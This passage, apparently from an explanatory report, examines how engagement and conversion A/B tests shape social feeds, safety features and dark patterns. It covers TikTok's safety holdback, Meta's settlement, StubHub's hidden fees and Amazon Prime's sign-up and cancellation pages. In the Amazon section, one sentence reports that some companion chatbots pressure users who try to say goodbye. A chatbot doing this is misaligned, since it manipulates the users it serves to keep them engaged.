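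| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of their own side and the other side narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

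Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Four of the five rankings appeared to increase time on X, and the fifth, Diverse Approval, reduced it.

Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. The result for X supports them, because it suggests that X's own ranking was not getting as much of these users' time as it could. A company in that position can make its feed less divisive and also increase engagement. The conclusion is less convincing for Facebook. A loss of 0.37 minutes is 22 seconds a day, more than twice the nine-second gain that justified a launch in the worked example of an A/B test. Participants in the toxicity experiment used Facebook on their computers for about 14 minutes a day. If use was similar here, 22 seconds would be a fall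 of about 2.6%, which a large company would take seriously.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts that users did not follow. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experiences. According to Northwestern University, a Bluesky feed designed to show less toxic content did not reduce users' enjoyment.

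The polarisation result could still be partly luck. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and even if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between groups, but those who stayed may have minded the changes less than those who left.

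Because the experiment ran for months, it helps test whether small effects on polarisation add up over time. By the end, the thermometer gap had moved by less than the roughly two degrees Piccardi and colleagues found after about a week on X. This is evidence against steady accumulation, though the rankings were different and the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The experiment also left creators' incentives unchanged, so a platform-wide launch could have a larger effect.

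### Instagram without its ranking

In September 2026, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told journalists in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users turn off the app's ranking, and that satisfaction also drops sharply. He said a chronological feed gets "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to switch ranking off.

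Neither claim comes with published data. The figure of "as much as" 50% could describe the average user, the most affected group or the first few days after a switch. It also matters whether Instagram assigned people to the chronological feed at random or only observed those who chose it. In Meta's 2020 election experiment, which did assign people at random, a chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth.

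Constantin objects that Mosseri was presenting less time on the app as a harm to users, when the law is meant to reduce that time. This is a fair objection about engagement, but it doesn't address Mosseri's claim about satisfaction. If people are much less satisfied with a chronological feed, ranking gives them something they value. The audit of Twitter found that users slightly preferred ranked tweets overall, which is consistent with a small drop in satisfaction but not a steep one.

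Even if Mosseri is right on both points, a chronological feed is only one alternative. Brands that post all day fill it up, which would not happen with a ranking that demoted frequent posters. Instagram could not learn from the result whether users prefer its current ranking to one that predicts what they will be glad to have seen.

### Launch decisions at Facebook, Instagram and TikTok

Facebook faced the choice when it tried to reduce posts that its users considered harmful. Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel of the *New York Times* reported in November 2020 that the company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and tested a feed that demoted them.

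People in the test saw fewer of these posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version that left more of the objectionable posts in the feed. It did not reduce the number of sessions or the time people spent on Facebook, and the company launched it.

Kohavi and colleagues recommended measuring sessions per user at Bing. Facebook applied the same measure to its feed and, as a result, weakened a change that improved the feed by its users' own standard. The company compromised by launching some demotion. It might also have had a reasonable motive, because people may have opened the app less often for the same reason that they felt lonelier in the mental-health study. But Facebook reportedly based the decision on how often people returned, and it could have asked users which feed they preferred.

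According to *Time* magazine's November 2025 report on the filing that revealed Project Mercury, the plaintiffs also allege that Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 making all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, so that adult strangers could not easily contact them. The company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year as a result. The plaintiffs say the change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day and that several other teams supported it, but that Meta did not launch it at the time.

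Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16 in 2021. It extended this protection to older teenagers with Teen Accounts, which Meta (2026) says it launched in 2024. If the allegation is accurate, millions of teenagers had accounts that were public by default for years after the company's staff had advised against it. Meta disputes the plaintiffs' account, and an estimate of lost users does not prove that Meta delayed the change for that reason.

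TikTok's daily time limit, a safety feature, barely reduced teenagers' use of the app, although its stated purpose is to help them limit it. The feature interrupts them after an hour of use and lets them continue. According to documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, which Bobby Allyn, Sylvia Goodman and Dara Kerr reported for NPR in October 2024, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%.

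According to the same documents, TikTok judged the feature partly by whether news coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. TikTok said the lawsuit quoted its documents selectively. A prompt can help a minority of users even if average use hardly changes. If one teenager in 20 used the app for half an hour less a day and the rest ignored the prompt, the average would fall by 1.5 minutes.

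These cases suggest that judging safety features by engagement can favour weak ones. For example, a company might have three designs for a time limit: a prompt that people can dismiss, which cuts use by 1%; a prompt with a ten-minute wait, which cuts it by 5%; and a firm limit, which cuts it by 15%. If the company rejects any change that cuts use by more than 2%, it will launch only the first. It can then truthfully list a time limit among its safety tools, despite having rejected the two more effective versions. The problem is greatest for features meant to reduce overuse, because they can't succeed without lowering engagement. By contrast, a feature that blocks messages from strangers might protect people with little effect on engagement.

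### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation system to stop people from seeing one potentially harmful video after another on the same theme, such as loneliness or extreme dieting. That December, it announced that it was testing ways to avoid such clusters. But the company did not apply the change to about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, including minors. Bloomberg revealed this in August 2026, citing a TikTok document that a court had sealed.

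TikTok calls this kind of holdback a "backtest". *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the backtest ran for up to a year and that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". The document described the decision as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of daily users, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026).

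On 25 January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, to the group without the safeguard. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok reviewed his account in a 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg journalists asked it about teenagers' safety. The review covered the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. TikTok found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break its rules. Almost 10% did break its rules, specifically those against normalising suicide or self-harm (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). TikTok wrote in the review that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design".

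The review is evidence of what TikTok showed him, but it does not establish that the videos caused his death or that the safeguard would have prevented it, because one person's history has no control group. TikTok could answer part of the wider question by comparing the 15 million users in the holdback with everyone else. This would show how far the safeguard reduced people's exposure to runs of dark videos, and whether it worked as well for teenagers as for adults.

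US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for those results in a letter to TikTok's chief executives on 19 August 2026 (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). They accepted that "testing for effectiveness is common practice", but objected that TikTok seemed to care more about the safeguard's effect on engagement, and that it had included minors in the test. They asked the company to answer 13 questions by 1 September, including whether it had ever dropped a safety feature because of its effect on engagement and whether it still withheld protections from minors to measure business results.

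TikTok did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter. It had earlier said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that it invests heavily in finding and removing content that breaks its rules. This statement does not address the experiment, since most of the videos in the review broke no rules.

TikTok gave a fuller answer in court after New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit. She argued that TikTok had made the app "less safe by design" for people in such tests. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that TikTok confirmed some users in its tests continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

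The two sides use different baselines. People in the holdback lost nothing compared with the app as it was before the change, but unlike the other 90% of users, they went without a protection that TikTok had built because it thought the old feed could do harm. A holdback is easier to defend when nobody knows whether a change helps than when the company already believes that it protects children.

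TikTok also did not need such a large group to measure daily use. If half of all users open the app on a given day, comparing 15 million people with the remaining 135 million gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. With a holdback of 1.5 million, the margin would be about 0.08 points, still small enough to detect a change from 50% to 49.9%. TikTok could have given the safeguard to another 13.5 million people and lost very little information.

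New York's lawsuit also describes a placebo test of "Algo Refresh", a tool TikTok offers to people who want to reset their recommendations, for instance to get away from upsetting videos. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the state's claim that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, then compared them with users who had the working tool to see the effect on time spent and advertising revenue. A product manager allegedly objected that the feature was about giving people control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

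A placebo controls for the expectation effects that weakened the deactivation experiments. Giving some users a dummy reset button separates the effect of new recommendations from the effect of pressing the button. But it misleads people who have asked for help, and the outcomes TikTok allegedly measured were commercial. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice.

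### What the courts have decided

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over a young woman's addiction to social media and ordered them to pay millions of dollars, according to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures*. The same month, New Mexico won a jury verdict against Meta under the state's consumer-protection law.

The companies have also argued that the lawsuits should be blocked by Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In August 2026, a federal appeals court let the cases continue. It held that the law gives companies a defence against liability, not a general immunity from being sued, as Axios reports.

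A negligence verdict includes a narrow finding about causation. California jurors must decide whether a company's carelessness was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming one person. They hear about that person's life, the design of the apps and what the company knew, and they weigh competing expert testimony. They do not have to decide how much of the harm came from ranking rather than from notifications or endless scrolling, or whether the average user is worse off. A consumer-protection case can depend instead on whether a company misled the public.

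Such a verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments. Suppose a platform worsened the mental health of one user in a thousand by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. The average would fall by 0.001 standard deviations, a sixtieth of the effect that researchers found for Facebook and far too little for any of those experiments to detect. Across 100 million users, 100,000 people would have been badly affected. The jury thought one person was harmed in this way, but we can't infer from its verdict how many others were.

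In the next major trial, four states led by California took Meta to court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. Meta settled eight days later, before a jury could decide. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and could cost the company about $17 billion, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). Florida and New Mexico are not part of the deal.

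The settlement contains no finding that Meta's products harmed anyone, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid a small chance of an enormous penalty. If Meta had seen a 10% chance of losing $200 billion, its expected loss would have been $20 billion, and settling for less would have made sense even if it thought the states' case was weak. The most Meta could pay under the main agreement is about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue, a sum Florida's attorney general called "peanuts". Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that revenue as $201 billion.

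The design terms are more specific than the payment. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, Meta agreed to:

- limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, with only a parent able to extend this;
- block the apps overnight and mute notifications during school hours by default;
- hide counts of likes and reactions by default, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- let teenagers choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, or let parents make these the default.

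The two hours cover Facebook and Instagram combined, and the overnight block runs from midnight to 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The terms still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General's office announced them.

A time limit that a teenager can't dismiss should reduce use by much more than TikTok's prompt. The case for the chronological option is weaker. The experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and X had mixed results, and nobody has published a comparable one on teenagers using Instagram. The negotiators may have had good reasons to include the option, such as giving families a choice, but its presence in the agreement is not evidence that ranking harms teenagers.

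An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. But none of the terms EPIC lists governs A/B tests or the metrics Meta uses to decide what to launch. Meta could switch on every required setting and still use engagement to choose between versions of everything else. EPIC calls the commitments an improvement but notes that many overlap with protections Meta already says it offers.

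Carville and Mekelburg report that about $5.3 billion of the payment is due only if TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, agree to similar changes and make comparable contributions. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that the protections will work only if other platforms have them too. This argument suits Meta commercially, but the toxicity experiment gives it some support, since people who found Facebook less engaging spent more time elsewhere. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can still open TikTok. In September 2026, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how its app works for teenagers in that state, while other states' cases against it continue.

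## How tests of sign-ups and sales produce dark patterns

Shops and subscription services test their checkout pages much as social networks test their feeds. They usually judge the result by the conversion rate, the share of visitors who complete an action such as buying a ticket or starting a free trial. Engagement builds up over many visits, and people who dislike a service can stop using it, but a conversion takes one click and counts even if the visitor misread the button.

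A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they did not intend or would not make if informed. Examples include a fee that appears only on the last page and a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero. Some companies build dark patterns on purpose, but testing can also lead a company to adopt one without anyone meaning to deceive users.

### How a conversion test rewards confusion

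In an invented example, a music service shows 100,000 visitors a button labelled "Start free trial, then $10 a month". Another 100,000 see one labelled "Continue".

| | Clear button | "Continue" button |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribed on purpose | 4,000 | 3,900 |
| Subscribed by mistake | 200 | 900 |
| Conversion rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The company's records contain only the last row. The difference is more than six standard errors, so the team launches "Continue" and reports a 14% gain, although fewer people wanted the service.

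Repeated tests can make a page much less clear, even if no designer means to mislead anyone. Suppose designers propose 20 small changes to wording and layout. Ten happen to make the page slightly clearer and cut sign-ups by 2% each, while the other ten make it slightly less clear and raise sign-ups by 2% each. If the tests are large enough to detect these differences, the company keeps only the ten changes that raise sign-ups. Together, they raise sign-ups by 22%, but each designer has seen only that a new label or a paler link led to more sign-ups than the old one.

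Honest improvements, such as a faster page or a better description, also raise conversion, so how much a site comes to rely on confusing its users depends on which ideas its staff propose. Many of the questionable ideas have come from "growth" teams, which combine designers, programmers and marketers. An early growth success was Hotmail's decision in 1996 to add an advertisement for itself to every email its users sent. Once a service has signed up most of the people it can reach, a growth team may turn to getting more money from existing users. The team may expect from psychology that urgency sells, and it can run a test to find out whether a fake timer should start at five minutes or fifteen.

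### StubHub's test of hidden fees

StubHub, a site where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events, has provided some of the best evidence on how much a company gains by hiding fees. From January 2014, the site included all fees in its prices from the first page. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment that the company ran from 19 to 31 August 2015 in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Half of American visitors, chosen at random, saw prices without fees until they reached the checkout, where StubHub added about 15% plus any delivery charge. Several million people took part.

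| Outcome | Late fees compared with upfront fees |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +21% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14% |
| Spending per buyer | +5% |
| Chance of selecting a ticket | +19% |
| Chance of completing the purchase at the final step | −45% |

People who saw the fees late often gave up when the full price appeared, but so many more of them had reached that point that sales still rose.

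Showing the fee only at checkout also led people to choose more expensive seats. A buyer with $100 to spend can afford a ticket listed at $87, which comes to $100 with the fee. If the fee is hidden until checkout, the same buyer may pick a ticket listed at $100 and then find that it costs $115. Fewer than a quarter of people who saw the fee late went back to look at other tickets. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to these more expensive choices.

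Experience with the site protected users only a little. Showing fees late still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited at least ten times before. Buyers who were shown fees late were slightly more likely than the others to buy again within a year, but StubHub began showing fees late to everyone on 1 September, so both groups were buying under the same design for most of that year. The comparison therefore measures the lasting effect of less than two weeks of seeing fees late, and cannot show whether customers leave a site that hides its fees for years.

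StubHub had already seen a similar result in 2012, when it showed upfront fees for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Visitors were about 13% less likely to buy tickets to those matches, though the estimate was imprecise. The company adopted upfront fees in 2014 anyway, so its managers could evidently overrule the result of a sales test. It abandoned upfront fees 20 months later, after the second test.

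*Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), a University of California, Berkeley article, quotes Steve Tadelis, one of the researchers, as saying that "the harm to consumers is clear from our study". The experiment shows that people spent more than they would have if they had known the price. It did not measure whether they regretted it, and some got better seats for their money.

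### Mild and aggressive designs

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured people's reactions as well as their choices. They offered American adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan at the end of a survey. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and told them the truth afterwards.

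One group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen recommended accepting and offered "other options" instead of a way to decline, and people who still wanted to decline had to say that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added more screens and made people wait on each. The table combines the published acceptance rates with figures on anger and drop-outs that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator.

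| | Neutral | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Left the survey | – | 1.5% | 11.1% |

The aggressive design multiplied the acceptance rate by 3.7, although the figure in the law school's article is more than four. The acceptance rates exclude people who quit. Counting those people as refusals lowers the aggressive design's rate to about 37%, which is still the highest of the three.

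A company that looked only at conversion would launch the aggressive version. If it also tracked complaints and abandoned purchases as guardrails, it might launch the mild version instead, which more than doubled sign-ups without making people noticeably angrier. These guardrails catch designs that annoy people, but people who don't notice a trick have no reason to complain. In the mild condition, people with less education were more likely to accept, even after the researchers controlled for income.

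In a second experiment by the same pair, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective dark patterns, while messages urging people to act at once made no difference.

*Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025) tested whether people can resist these designs when they try. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues built privacy settings for a video-streaming site and told participants to protect their privacy as much as possible. Obstruction, preselected options and confusing wording still led many of them to give up information. This suggests that dark patterns can work even on people who care about the outcome.

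Both studies used research participants, who may click through quickly to finish. Customers spending money at a shop they know could be more careful or more trusting.

### Amazon's tests of a clearer sign-up page

Amazon Prime costs American members $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and gives them free delivery, video and other benefits. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon, alleging that it had tricked millions of people into joining and then made it hard to leave. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) gives an unusually detailed account of how a company used its own tests. It presents only the FTC's side, and the public version blacks out the size of the effects.

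According to the complaint, shoppers saw a page before checkout with a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it enrolled them in a free trial of Prime, which turned into a paid subscription unless they cancelled. To decline the trial, they had to find a less prominent link worded as a refusal of fast, free shipping.

Two parts of Amazon judged this page differently. The company assessed its Prime division by the number of subscribers, and its Shopping Design group partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. In 2018 a project to make the page clearer tested three changes on a small share of American customers:

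- a button that read "Start your 30-day FREE trial";
- a refusal that read simply "No Thanks";
- the price and automatic renewal stated outside the small print.

The FTC alleges that the Prime division ended the project because the changes reduced subscriptions. The following year, an executive allegedly told staff to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon launched clearer pages in the United States. By November the Prime division was on course to miss its financial goals, and the company restored the old version.

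The complaint says that staff persuaded Amazon to experiment with clearer designs four times between 2018 and 2021, and that executives reversed the changes each time. Its detailed account differs for 2021. After describing the abandoned test in 2018, the veto in 2019 and the reversal in 2020, it says Amazon decided in 2021 to make changes under pressure from regulators in the United States and Europe.

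An internal memo from 2020, quoted by the FTC, faulted Amazon for judging each clearer design by its effect on "paid members and signups" compared with the existing page. In the music service example, restoring the clear button would look like a 12.5% loss, even though slightly more people would subscribe on purpose. When the baseline is a confusing page, every accidental sign-up that a clearer design prevents shows up as a loss in a conversion test. The memo proposed also considering members' trust in the company.

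A fall in sign-ups could mean that fewer people joined by accident, or that some who might have enjoyed Prime changed their minds on seeing the price. To tell the two apart, a company could check how many people who joined through each page used the benefits, asked for refunds or later said they had never meant to join. Amazon had some of this evidence. The FTC says Amazon's surveys recorded people who cancelled because they had not intended to sign up, and that in September 2020 the company estimated how many subscribers did not know they were members.

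One executive allegedly told designers that people who joined Prime unknowingly would see how good it was and stay. This could be true of some members, but another internal memo warned that people who didn't realise they had joined could pay for several months without using it.

The FTC also describes a cancellation process that Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Joining took one or two clicks, while leaving took at least six, over four pages with fifteen options. Amazon allegedly measured the process by how many cancellations it prevented. By that measure, a customer who accepts a better offer and one who gives up in frustration both count as successes. So do people who left halfway because they thought they had finished, a problem that Amazon's own staff had noticed. Some companion chatbots put similar pressure on users who try to say goodbye.

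### What the court decided and what Amazon admitted

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a US law from 2010, requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the important terms first, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges (JURIST, *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*, 2025).

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the first condition by collecting billing details before it disclosed all of Prime's terms. Amazon argued that it obtained consent to use those details at the same moment as it showed the terms. Chun found this argument incompatible with the wording of the law, Courthouse News reports. The trial opened five days later, and the two sides settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes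 for Prime Memberships* (2025).

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Amazon took billing details before disclosing all the terms | The judge ruled that it did |
| Cancelling Prime was not simple | Alleged; the case settled before the jury could decide |
| Executives kept confusing pages because clearer ones cut sign-ups | Alleged, with quotations from internal documents |
| Amazon broke the law | The judge found one violation; Amazon admitted none |

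The ruling concerned the order of steps in the checkout. It did not decide why Amazon chose its designs or how it used its tests, the questions most relevant to A/B testing. The documents are still some evidence on these questions, because they record what staff wrote before the lawsuit. When the FTC announced the settlement, it quoted one that called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". But the agency chose the quotations, and a jury never heard Amazon's full reply to them. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt, and that Amazon said it worked hard to make joining and leaving clear and simple.

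Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. Keller and Heckman's *Amazon to Pay Record $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that Amazon must also let people cancel by the same method they used to join, and replace the button that made people say they did not want free shipping. The order lasts ten years and an independent monitor will check compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Amazon said the terms largely matched what it already did, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*.

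The settlement is a tenth of the $25 billion that Prime fees bring in each year, according to the FTC. The court documents do not show how much the clearer pages cost Amazon. If the pages had cut membership by 2%, Amazon would have lost about $500 million a year in fees, and the settlement would equal five years of that loss.

### Whether testing makes dark patterns more common

The StubHub and Amazon cases don't show that a series of tests can produce a deceptive design by accident, although the gradual drift in the example of 20 small changes is plausible. StubHub deliberately tested a method that other ticket sellers already used, and the public part of the FTC's complaint doesn't explain how Amazon first arrived at its orange button.

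Dark patterns are also older than online experiments. Shops advertised false closing-down sales long before the internet, and a website can copy a trick without testing it. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur and colleagues scanned about 11,000 shopping sites and found dark patterns on roughly 11% of them. They also identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, which a small shop could install with a few lines of code. Popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns. This would be expected if testing spreads them, since large sites run more tests, but large sites also have bigger marketing teams and more pages.

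The two company cases support a narrower claim, that conversion tests make honest designs harder to keep. StubHub showed its fees upfront but stopped after measuring how much revenue this lost. Amazon allegedly launched clearer pages and withdrew them within months. Without tests, managers would have had a vaguer idea of how many sales or sign-ups clearer designs lost, and might have been more willing to accept the loss. They might also have overestimated the loss and never tried those designs.

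Tests can also give companies reasons to avoid deception. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 34,000 customers in which a German cinema chain hid the surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, and the chain sold no more tickets. That result gives a manager no commercial reason to hide the surcharge. Amazon's tests also gave staff who wanted clearer pages evidence that the existing wording affected who signed up.

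Companies' test records could show whether testing favours deceptive designs overall or filters them out. Independent reviewers could judge every version that a group of companies had tested, without knowing the results. If 10% of the tested versions were deceptive but 25% of the launched ones were, selection by conversion would be favouring deception. If only 5% of the launched versions were deceptive, testing would be filtering it out. The reviewers would also need to know which versions managers would have chosen without a test, since some people pick manipulative designs on instinct. Amazon's settlement requires it to keep detailed records of successive versions, as National Law Review notes, but the company does not have to publish them.

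Researchers could also study this from outside the companies, using archived copies of their web pages. In *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), Koning, Hasan and Chatterji tracked when about 35,000 start-ups began using A/B testing tools. With similar data, researchers could check whether dark patterns increased more at companies that adopted the tools than at similar companies that had not yet done so. A larger increase would suggest that testing encourages dark patterns, but a company may start testing at the same time as it hires a growth team or comes under pressure to make money, and those changes could also explain the increase.

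### What the law requires

American law has no general ban on dark patterns. The FTC relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, and on ROSCA for subscriptions. In October 2024 it adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to apply, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. That left ROSCA and state laws to govern cancellation. Under California's privacy law, an agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent.

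The rules on fees are stricter. Since May 2025 an FTC rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term accommodation to include mandatory fees in any price they show, so StubHub could no longer lawfully repeat its 2015 experiment in the United States. Canada had already banned leaving mandatory fees out of advertised ticket prices, and fined Ticketmaster $4 million for doing so in 2019. In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over its later conduct, accusing it of misleading buyers with hidden fees and countdown timers, according to Deceptive Design, a website that catalogues such cases.

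The European Union comes closer to a general ban. Article 25 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It does not cover practices that already fall under EU consumer or data-protection law, so an older directive on unfair commercial practices still governs many checkout tricks. Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide an easily found way to withdraw from a contract online during the legal cooling-off period, usually 14 days. This helps only people who notice an accidental subscription within that period. The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a further proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of the year.

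A company can break these laws without intending to deceive anyone, so it cannot excuse a misleading page by saying that the page won a fair test. Intent and knowledge can still affect the punishment. The FTC can obtain civil penalties under ROSCA only if it shows that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful. Tests of clearer pages can help prove this, and the FTC tried to use Amazon's tests in this way. A company that never tests a clearer page creates less evidence against itself, so the threat of penalties could discourage the experiments that would show how many customers sign up by mistake.

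## How short tests miss the loss of trust

StubHub's test of hidden fees lasted less than two weeks, and few people buy concert tickets twice in that time. If customers feel cheated and stop buying, the drop in sales may take months to appear. A company that decides within weeks will have launched the change by then.

### Why the damage arrives late

Suppose a news app adopts misleading headlines, which raise clicks from the first day but leave readers disappointed on one visit in ten. A typical reader opens the app twice a week and gives up on it after the third disappointment. During a two-week test, this reader makes four visits and has a 0.4% chance of giving up. Half of such readers will have left after about three months, and more than 99% after a year.

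Bing once made its search results worse on purpose to study how people respond. Users put more effort into rewording their queries, but they "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently", according to a published account that Sigerson and colleagues quote. Some participants in their workshop said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size.

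Because a loss of trust reduces visits gradually, a harmful change can easily pass a two-week test. In a hypothetical example, a new design raises clicks per visit by 1% immediately but eventually reduces visits by 3%. Half of that loss occurs in the first month, half of the remainder in the second, and so on.

| When the team measures | Clicks per visit | Visits | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
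| Average over the first two weeks | +1% | −0.4% | +0.6% |
| After three months | +1% | −2.6% | −1.7% |
| After a year | +1% | −3.0% | −2.0% |

A team that decided after two weeks would launch the design, having seen only about 15% of the eventual loss of visits.

People who leave can also distort the figures. If 1,000 users average 30 minutes a day and a change drives away 100 light users who spent 10 minutes each, the remaining 900 average 32.2 minutes. Time per active user rises by 7% while total time falls by 3%. A company can avoid this error by counting everyone it originally assigned to the test and recording zero for those who no longer visit. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, describes this approach for measures such as clicks and time spent. But the approach can't account for people who left before the test began. Each new test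 draws on users who put up with the earlier changes, and they may also be more tolerant of the next one.

Some damage appears early if a team looks at the daily figures. Microsoft's news page once replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened a Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on that button, 27% on the button next to it, and 4.7% across the whole page. The increase in clicks on the new button shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people were clicking it expecting it to work as before, then trying the button next to it to see whether anything still worked. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more users.

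### How Google measured "ads blindness"

Google developed the best-known method for separating what users learn over time from their immediate reaction to a change. It uses "ads blindness" to describe users becoming less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones, and "sightedness" to describe the opposite. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough. The immediate effect of showing different ads is much larger than the learned effect, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, which can hide the learning.

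Their solution has two stages. For several months, group A sees the usual ads and group B sees the new selection. Then both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference must come from what they experienced before:

learned effect = (click rate of group B − click rate of group A) / click rate of group A

Suppose group B sees 10% more ads than group A for three months, and then both groups see the usual number. If group A then clicks on 5.0% of the ads and group B on 4.4%, the learned effect is −12%. On the first day of the test, the extra ads might have brought 10% more clicks. After three months, showing 10% more ads brings 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 times as many clicks as showing the usual number, a loss of about 3%.

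This design gives no answer until the treatment is over, so Google added another group. Every day it picks a fresh random set of people who normally see the usual ads and shows them the new selection for that day only. It then compares them with group B, which has had the new selection since the start:

learned effect on day t = click rate of group B on day t − click rate of the fresh group on day t

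Both groups see the same kind of ads on the same day, so the season affects them equally. In ten such comparisons, the learned effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following the curve

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−rt))

where L∞ is the final effect and r is the speed of learning. A team that knows r can estimate the final effect before the curve flattens.

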